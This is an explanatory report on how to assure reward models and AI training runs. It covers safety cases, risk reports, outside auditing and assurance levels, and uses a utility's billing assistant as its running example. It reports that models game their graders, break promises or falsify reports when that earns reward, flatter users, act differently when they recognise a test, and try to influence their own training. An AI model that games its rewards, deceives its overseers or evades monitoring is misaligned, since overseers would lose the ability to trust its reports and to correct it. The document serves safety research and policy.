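| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Switching the grader's preference roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. The 87% rate of promise-breaking was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents did not create the behaviour. It nearly disappeared once the model had learned from them that the grader rewards honesty. Results were similar in a test where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

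The promise test closely resembles situations in the documents, which may have made the effect larger than it would be elsewhere. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. The result comes from one training run.

### A replication that found nothing

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. RLVR is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, such as rewards for answers that a program can check. Olmo 3 suits the question well because the research institute Ai2, which developed it, published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The replication's code and outputs are public.

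One possible explanation is that Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking. The models have 7 and 32 billion parameters, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, and models this small may not have a clear enough representation of a grader to act on. Their reinforcement learning may also have been too short, or included too few tasks where attending to the grader increases reward.

The other possibility is that the method is less sensitive on such models. Højmark and colleagues retrained all of o3's weights but only small added components in the open models, and the fine-tuned models released from the Olmo replication are also add-ons of this sort. Højmark and colleagues report that models often failed to recall the documents' content in some tasks. Their results on open models also vary widely. In gpt-oss-120b, training the model to hack its rewards raised the average shift towards the grader on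 one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 to only 15 points, although that model had also learned to hack.

Testing the method on a version of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader would help to decide between these explanations. If the method detects reward-seeking in that version but not in the ordinary one, the negative result is evidence that ordinary Olmo doesn't seek reward. If it detects reward-seeking in neither, we learn little about Olmo. For now, a developer can't assume that reinforcement learning does or doesn't produce reward-seeking, and has to measure it in the policy in question.

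### Which traits training spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), led by Teun van der Weij with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the wider question of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait spread, and tests it on several training set-ups and models.

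A simpler calculation shows why such pressures matter. Suppose each round of training multiplies a response's weight by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward, and responses with a certain trait score 0.02 points more than the rest. After 200 rounds, the odds of the trait have grown by a factor of $e^{4}$, or about 55, so a trait that began in 1 response in 1,000 now appears in about 1 in 20. The extra 0.02 points might be a small error by the reward model or might reflect a real difference in quality. If the trait earns no extra reward, training doesn't select for or against it, and its frequency depends on the initial policy and chance.

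The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. Suppose developers train a model with 1,000 updates. In a single environment, all 1,000 can reinforce a habit that works only there. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, only 10 can reinforce each such habit, but all 1,000 can still reinforce a strategy of working out what the grader rewards. In the toy model, such a strategy comes to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough.

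Adding bills with many layouts is the right way for the supplier to get rid of the copying policy, but it could also make the score-guided policy more likely. Varied layouts alone are therefore weak evidence that the supplier has trained the honest policy.

Broad generalisation can also be useful. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness and humility. Compared with a baseline that used the same amount of computation, the trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations. When the training covered only health conversations, the model still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking in other subjects. The gains also persisted when prompts pushed the model towards harmful behaviour.

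Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the core results on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, with only 100 training steps. The effect was much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. Anthropic found that models which learned to hack their rewards on coding tasks went on to misbehave on unrelated tasks, and Golechha, Black and Bloom followed up this finding in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Together, these studies give a good reason to make reward models accurate, because what a reward model rewards in one subject can affect how the policy behaves in others.

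But a reward-seeker that recognises alignment tests would also be expected to score highly on them. The improvement that carried over from health to other subjects could come from the policy becoming more honest, or partly from it learning that graders reward honesty. Applying the method with opposing documents to models trained on beneficial traits would test this directly.

Developers also have few dependable ways to change a policy's motives. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) discusses inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for the reward hack during training so that the model learns it as obedience to an instruction rather than as a way to get reward. Puria worries that training may instead reinforce reward-seeking and tie it to particular environments. Nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen.

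### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, illustrates a more ordinary gap between evidence about rewards and evidence about a policy. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after its release.

According to OpenAI's account, published the following week, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called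 wrong. It then promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and add sycophancy to its tests.

*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a hostile post written in a single afternoon, blames the thumbs data directly and says the model continued to harm some users after the withdrawal. In OpenAI's account, several changes interacted. That makes the case more instructive for anyone who tests reward models, because each signal can be accurate about what it measures while the combination rewards the wrong thing.

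Suppose the supplier combines a score for accuracy with one for customer satisfaction. An unwelcome but correct reply gets 1.0 for accuracy and 0.2 for satisfaction, and a soothing, partly wrong one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy has 80% of the weight, the correct reply scores higher, at 0.84 to 0.66. With equal weights it scores lower, at 0.60 to 0.75. Testing the two scorers separately would give the same results under either weighting, so the supplier has to test the combined score, and then the policy trained with it.

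A policy can learn to flatter because flattery earns reward, without representing the grader, so this episode can be explained without reward-seeking. It does show that people who simply talked to the policy noticed a problem that did not show up in the numbers.

### Evidence about the policy itself

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the evidence about a policy into fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, each with its own weaknesses.

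Fixed tests measure known risks, and developers can repeat them on every version, but they mislead when the policy recognises them. Suppose a policy recognises 80% of test cases and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. The measured rate will be 1%, but the rate for customers, whose messages don't look like tests, will be 5%. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean tests support a limit of 0.1%, but only for conversations that look as much like tests as those did.

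This problem can grow during training. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) compared two versions of Olmo that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version mentioned being tested roughly twice as often. They also cite work showing that awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are. A developer can report results separately for cases where the policy mentions a test, but a policy may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

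Monitoring that reads only a model's reasoning can also miss reward-seeking. In tests designed to reveal this behaviour, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without openly reasoning about the grader. Monitors should therefore also look at actions, such as opening a grading script.

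Models may also reason about their training. OpenAI has described an internal model that sometimes considered, during reinforcement learning, what training would reinforce, and in some cases asked for its output to be left out of training. Good behaviour during training is weaker evidence if the model chose it with training in mind.

Some failures appear only when a model is used for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that had not appeared in pre-deployment tests. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Pausing was possible because few people were using the model, which is a good reason to release models in stages.

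In an adversarial audit, investigators look for problems that nobody has specified in advance. Anthropic tried this on a model it had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) releases a similar model so that others can test their auditing methods. As with planted faults in a reward model, an audit that finds nothing is stronger evidence if the same auditors have found hidden objectives before. Independence also helps. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside organisations assess its models and monitoring from within the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

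For the supplier, a claim about the trained assistant might read as follows.

> In at most 1 in 1,000 live conversations about billing, the assistant promises a refund that the supplier does not owe. This limit holds whether or not anything in the conversation suggests that someone is scoring it.

Evidence about the reward model supports only the first step towards this claim, that training rewarded the right replies. Any safety case for a training run would have to supply the rest from the policy:

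- at least 3,000 real customer messages from before the release, replayed to the trained assistant with nothing that marks them as a test, and a check of every reply;
- a comparison of two copies of the assistant, fine-tuned on documents with opposite accounts of whether the scorer or the supplier's management cares more about correct refunds;
- an audit by people who did not train the assistant and who have found planted objectives in similar models;
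- a staged release, with staff checking a random sample of live replies and not only those that customers complain about.

If the two copies behaved differently, the claim could still be true of today's conversations. But the supplier would know that the assistant's honesty depends on what it has learned about its scorer, and that the supplier can't rely on the earlier results once what the assistant has learned changes.

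## How strong the assurance standard should be

A supplier could collect evidence about its reward model for years without becoming certain. Someone has to decide how much is enough, and people who accept the same test results can still disagree about that. Some would require more evidence where an error could do more harm. Others want a full safety case before training or release. A third group will accept only guarantees that cover the worst case, and a fourth doubts that writing safety cases improves safety.

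### Matching the evidence to the stakes

Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, gave the best argument for a light standard in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if any small set of decisions matters little, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. Developers can then keep collecting judgements and retraining while the system is in use. Unfamiliar cases will cause errors, but retraining corrects them before they add up to serious harm, so nobody has to show in advance that the system will generalise.

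Suppose the gas and electricity supplier sends 2,000 billing replies a day, and each wrong one costs £200. At its limit of 1 error in 1,000, it loses £400 a day. Then an update raises the error rate to 1 in 100. If staff check 100 random replies a day, they have a 63% chance of seeing an error on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. In those three days, the assistant sends about 60 wrong replies, which cost £12,000. The supplier can repay that, and months of extra testing to rule out such an update could easily cost more.

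The argument holds only if people notice the errors and can put them right. It fails if the system could seize resources or corrupt its own training before anyone retrained it, a possibility Christiano's definition excludes. It also assumes the new judgements are correct. A customer who buys a heat pump on bad advice may not find out for 15 years, so retraining on customer feedback would repeat the mistake in the meantime.

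Safety engineers already set stricter requirements for greater risks. As Feakins and colleagues explain, British regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The person responsible must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Many industries also use risk assessments to set safety integrity levels, which specify how reliable a safeguard has to be.

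This approach gives little guidance for the most extreme risks. Feakins and colleagues point out that if there is even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe, the severity looks infinite, and multiplying probability by severity no longer helps anyone decide. They think ALARP eases this difficulty, but it leaves the judgement to whoever owns the risk. An AI developer that owns the risk also earns the revenue, while other people bear most of the harm.

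### Requiring a safety case first

If an error can't be undone, it makes sense to demand the argument for safety beforehand. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what a developer would have to show. The developer defines the whole system, including the people and ordinary software around the AI, and lists the outcomes it must never cause. It then justifies its assumptions about the setting and shows that the parts of the system are unlikely to cause those outcomes, first alone and then together. From this, the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below a threshold. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example and want lower thresholds for worse outcomes.

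They sort the possible arguments into four kinds. The last column of this table applies them to reward models.

| Argument | Claim | What a reward model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Almost nothing |
| Control | The AI could, but restrictions stop it | The score can serve as one restriction, such as a filter |
| Trustworthiness | The AI could, but it reliably behaves as intended | Evidence that training rewarded the intended behaviour |
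| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the AI to be safe | The reward model may be one of the advisers |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as AI systems become more capable. An inability argument can rest on tests of what the system still fails to do after developers have trained it to try. Trustworthiness arguments depend much more on generalisation. The system may meet cases in use that differ from those tested, and some inputs that cause disastrous behaviour may be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Clymer and colleagues think the most promising solutions to these problems will probably need fundamental research advances.

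Deference also lets errors accumulate along a chain of advisers. If one AI system vouches for the next, and each of ten such steps has an independent 99% chance of being sound, the whole chain has about a 90% chance of being sound. Developers build this kind of chain when they use an old reward model to label the training data for a new one.

There is also a good argument for requiring the case before training, not just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model used inside a company might also tamper with its successor. A simpler reason applies to reward models, since repairing a faulty one does not repair a policy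 that has already learned to exploit the fault.

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think that most of those sketched for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) have borrowed too little from safety engineering. The sketches use the name, the diagrams and the idea of a structured argument, and they justify the method by its record in other industries, which goes back to the British nuclear industry in 1965. But they concentrate on whether a finished system is safe to deploy and cover the decisions that shaped it in much less detail. Feakins and colleagues note that an aircraft is safe because engineers reduced the danger throughout its design, not because it didn't crash during testing. If the AI sketches leave out the methods that made safety cases work in other industries, the method's record there doesn't support them.

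For reward models, this criticism means that the case should cover who compared the responses, how long they had, and why the developers chose one kind of reward model over another. The comparison with aircraft is limited, though, because an engineer can calculate the stress on a turbine blade from its shape and material, while nobody can use a description of a reward model's training data to calculate how it will score a new response. Evidence about development therefore supports a weaker conclusion for a reward model than for a blade, and the case has to rely more on tests.

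Feakins and colleagues also object to Clymer and colleagues' recommendation to turn guidelines for safety cases into hard standards where possible. They argue that a safety case should respond to its context and change over time, which a fixed rule can't do. Both groups can be right about different parts of the evidence. A standard can fix the number of tests, such as 3,000 clean tests for a claim of 1 error in 1,000, because that number is calculated, but someone has to judge and argue each time whether the test cases resemble the intended use.

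### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 14 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had begun writing safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expected to increase capabilities significantly, according to 李 in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*. He added that OpenAI wanted other leading developers to do the same.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

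*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines. The documentation covers training, containment and monitoring. To make misaligned behaviour less likely, developers review the data, tune the graders, and use AI agents to find and repair training environments that a model could exploit. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

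The guidelines are also meant to prevent a team from approving its own work. Another employee looks for flaws in the case, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report that the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company has to be ready to pause every affected run at once.

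These rules deal with reward models more directly than most policies do, since a reward model is a grader. But 卜's account mentions no minimum accuracy for a grader and no amount of optimisation that it must withstand. One team could support its case with several training runs and fresh human ratings, another with a benchmark score, and both could say they had followed the guidelines, so the reviewers would have to notice the difference.

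### Accepting only guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much stricter standard for systems that could cause a catastrophe. It requires a mathematical model of how the AI's outputs affect the world, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within that model.

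The best reason to want a proof is that testing is limited. A proof covers every input the model of the world allows, including those testers would never think of. It also holds if the AI is searching for a weakness, whereas an error rate measured on random cases is weak evidence of what such a search would find.

The main obstacle to formally verifying a reward model is the lack of a specification. If developers could write down exactly what makes one response better than another, they would hardly need a reward model. Feakins and colleagues argue that formal methods will probably be hard to apply to large general-purpose neural networks, since engineers already doubt how practical they are for more modest software. Better automated provers could reduce that problem, but they would not supply the missing specification. A proof also doesn't cover events left out of the model of the world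 it relies on.

Guarantees are more realistic for how a system uses a reward model than for the reward model itself. For example, best-of-16 selection can make any kind of error at most sixteen times as likely as it is in a single sampled reply. A program that checks every price against the billing system provides another guarantee. Each rules out one way for replies to be very bad, though neither shows that they are good. A developer facing a severe risk should look for such guarantees before asking how accurate the reward model is.

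### The case against safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that safety cases are worth the effort. In comments collected in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, Greenblatt says that writing one would probably have "bad epistemic effects", because researchers would have to argue that a model is safe.

This could happen at the supplier if, halfway through a training run, staff ratings fall while a gold model's scores keep rising. Even an honest team that has to argue for safety will look for a reason to discount the ratings, such as a new group of raters, and may well find one, whereas a team that has to report risks would put the disagreement on the first page of its report.

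Greenblatt's other doubts are about incentives. Greenblatt thinks companies are unlikely to make a convincing safety case against severe risks if powerful AI arrives within about four years, and unlikely to slow down on their own if they can't. Researchers may then spend their time on tests that would reassure people if they went well but change nothing if they went badly. Greenblatt would rather see companies report the risks they find. Clymer also prefers risk reports for now, partly because safety cases take more work and face more political resistance, but says that thinking about safety cases helps clarify failures too rare for tests to reveal.

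Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's criticism applies to "paper safety" and not to a case that people build throughout development. But even with a better method, the people who write the case usually want the project to go ahead.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, which reviewers would read alongside the safety case. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft whose safety case had failed to reveal the danger. Feakins and colleagues object that proponents of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Neither point shows that using both would fail. OpenAI's dissent report is a modest version of this idea, though its author works for the company.

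There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases work, as some of their supporters admit. In a fairly cheap experiment, researchers could give 20 pairs of teams a reward model with the same planted fault, ask one team in each pair for a safety case and the other for a risk report, and count how many documents of each kind mention the fault. Until someone does this, the sensible precaution is to have different people write the safety case and the risk report.

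### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute comes down to facts about a particular use, and a developer can investigate them.

Whether a mistake can be reversed depends on how the reward model is used, not on the reward model itself. The same score can be used to pick a billing reply, where a mistake costs £200, and to approve instructions that fill a kitchen with gas. Time also matters. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update after three days, but that could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice.

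How strong the standard should be also depends on how fast optimisation finds errors compared with how fast people find them. Suppose 1 reply in 100,000 contains an exploit at the start of a training run, training doubles the odds of the exploit every 20 steps, and staff read 100 replies at each check.

| Steps since the start | Replies with the exploit | Chance that a check at this step finds one |
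|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 200 | 1.0% | 64% |
| 300 | 25% | Almost 100% |

If staff check every 100 steps, there is a good chance that they will miss the exploit until a quarter of replies contain it. If they check every 25 steps, they have about a 98% chance of finding it by step 225, when 2.4% of replies contain it. But if the odds of a reply containing the exploit double every 5 steps instead, about 91% of replies contain it by step 100. Monitoring and correction is therefore a reasonable standard for slow, closely watched training, but not for a run that can change a policy completely between two checks.

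How strong the standard should be also depends on whether safeguards fail together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of protection, including sandboxes during research, alignment tests and monitoring during internal use, and further safeguards after release. Layers like these can make a weak reward model acceptable if they fail independently. Suppose a filter misses 1 dangerous reply in 100, and staff who read the replies afterwards also miss 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, 1 dangerous reply in 10,000 gets past both. But if staff always miss a tenth of the replies the filter misses, about 1 in 900 does. A third safeguard that always missed those same replies would hardly improve on that.

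Testing each safeguard separately cannot show that they fail independently. To show that staff catch at least 99% of what the filter misses, the supplier needs about 300 of the filter's misses, all caught by staff. A filter that misses 1 in 100 dangerous replies produces 300 misses only after about 30,000 such replies, and testing the pair as a whole would also take about 30,000 tests without a failure. The supplier has to design the safeguards to be independent, for example by using one that doesn't share the reward model's labels or read the same text. Clymer similarly suggests using a varied group of AI models whose faults are unlikely to coincide for the most capable systems.

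### What laws and standards require

No law or technical standard in force sets an error rate, a number of tests or a limit on optimisation for reward models. The rules for frontier AI mostly require developers to write down how they manage serious risks and to follow what they have written.

California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them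 and reduce systemic risks, but it leaves the evidence about any reward model to the developer.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also cites ISO 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and the voluntary risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. A company could follow both and still train a policy against a reward model that nobody had tested under optimisation. Feakins and colleagues see the lack of industry standards as one of the main obstacles to AI safety cases, because engineers in other industries derive many detailed requirements from them. Carmakers, for example, can start from ISO 26262.

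National rules in the United States remain voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House, which *AISN #83* describes as a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord centres on independent audits and internal controls, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability and promised to support state laws until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

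The missing threshold also affects audits, because an auditor needs a specific claim to check. If a developer states in its framework only that it "evaluates its graders", an auditor can confirm that it did so but can't tell from this whether the graders are good enough.

### Who judges the evidence

Developers know most about their reward models and have the most to gain from approving them. Outside reviewers have less to gain but also know less, because they can't judge a training run from a finished model and a summary. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments help increase the number of third-party reviewers, and companies have begun to give some reviewers access.

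OpenAI's pilot of November 2026 is the most detailed example so far. Its four assessors have different jobs:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months. It will study whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them or their successors under control.
- METR, which evaluates dangerous capabilities and behaviour, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
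- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

One claim Apollo will test is that training did not give models an incentive for subversion. That is partly a claim about the reward. Apollo could refute it by finding transcripts in which a model evaded a safeguard and still scored well. Finding none would support the claim only if the same search had already found planted examples.

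Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which Transluce accepts no payment and can read safety case documentation, the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and may ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings. The public might therefore never learn of a fault in an internal model, where a fault in a reward model would first show up.

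Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches the same conclusion about access, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will study. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

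By early December, the parties disagreed about what OpenAI had agreed to. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Alex Meinke of Apollo complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, an assessor can't promise the public much if its scope depends on the company's interpretation.

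Assessors also rely on employees who will talk to them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their dismissal from OpenAI in October has made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. Jasmine Wang had helped to lead the company's safety case programme. According to an October report by the Associated Press, OpenAI says that the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns.

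Two proposals would make outside review stronger. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate disputes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would have assessors try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. This approach suits reward models well if the developer has stated a claim precise enough to test.

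Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies behind the accord have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for standards on internal controls and for reviews by their boards. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, it can replace one that finds too many problems. A regulator or an industry body could prevent this by assigning the auditor and collecting the fee from the company.

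### An illustrative standard with three levels

The following standard is an illustration, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it. It sets the level of assurance according to what happens after an error, using the supplier's three jobs as examples.

| | Level 1: easily corrected | Level 2: spreads before correction | Level 3: cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Picking the best of 16 billing replies | Training the assistant against the reward model | Blocking replies that could kill someone |
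| Evidence | 3,000 winning replies to separate new questions, all correct; tests on expected hard cases; 100 random checks a day | Several training runs taken past the planned stopping point; staff ratings throughout; 3,000 replies from the trained assistant, with no false promise of a refund; a search that also finds planted faults | A full safety case and a separate risk case; attacks by specialists; a second safeguard that does not use the reward model; 30,000 varied dangerous replies, none of which passes both |
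| Acceptance limit | 1 wrong reply in 1,000 | 1 false promise in 1,000; ratings never clearly below the reference policy's before the stopping point, in any run | 1 dangerous reply in 10,000 gets past both safeguards; no known repeatable way past them |
| Reviewer | Staff who did not build the reward model | A separate internal team with a veto, and an outside assessor who can see the training records | An outside body that the supplier did not choose, with the power to stop the use |
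| Expiry | After 12 months, or any change to the reward model, the assistant or the number of drafts | After 6 months, or before any new training run | After 3 months, after any change to either safeguard, or as soon as one dangerous reply gets past both |

The level 1 limit depends on how much the supplier can afford to lose, which is £400 a day in this example. A smaller company with 100 customers a day could accept a higher rate and run fewer tests. The level 3 limit depends on how often the danger arises. If the assistant drafts 1,000 dangerous replies a year, a limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow one a year to reach a customer, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow one a decade.

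Level 3 is deliberately expensive. If a gas engineer needs five minutes to confirm that each reply is dangerous, 30,000 replies take 2,500 hours. The supplier may decide that sending every message about gas safety to staff would be cheaper. That would be a good result, because the supplier would no longer be using the reward model for a task it can't afford to test.

The table has no fourth level for uses in which one error could kill thousands of people. No feasible number of tests would support a low enough limit, and the other evidence available for a reward model is too weak to make up the difference. A developer in that position should design the system so that a wrong score can cause a catastrophe only if several unrelated safeguards also fail. If that isn't possible, evidence about the reward model can't justify the use.

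Developers will have an incentive to assign their uses too low a level, so the reviewer should set the level. The reviewer should also check how the system uses the score now, since uses change. If the supplier saves the replies that its reward model picked and later trains the assistant on them, it has moved from level 1 to level 2, even if nobody at the company thinks of this as training against the reward model.
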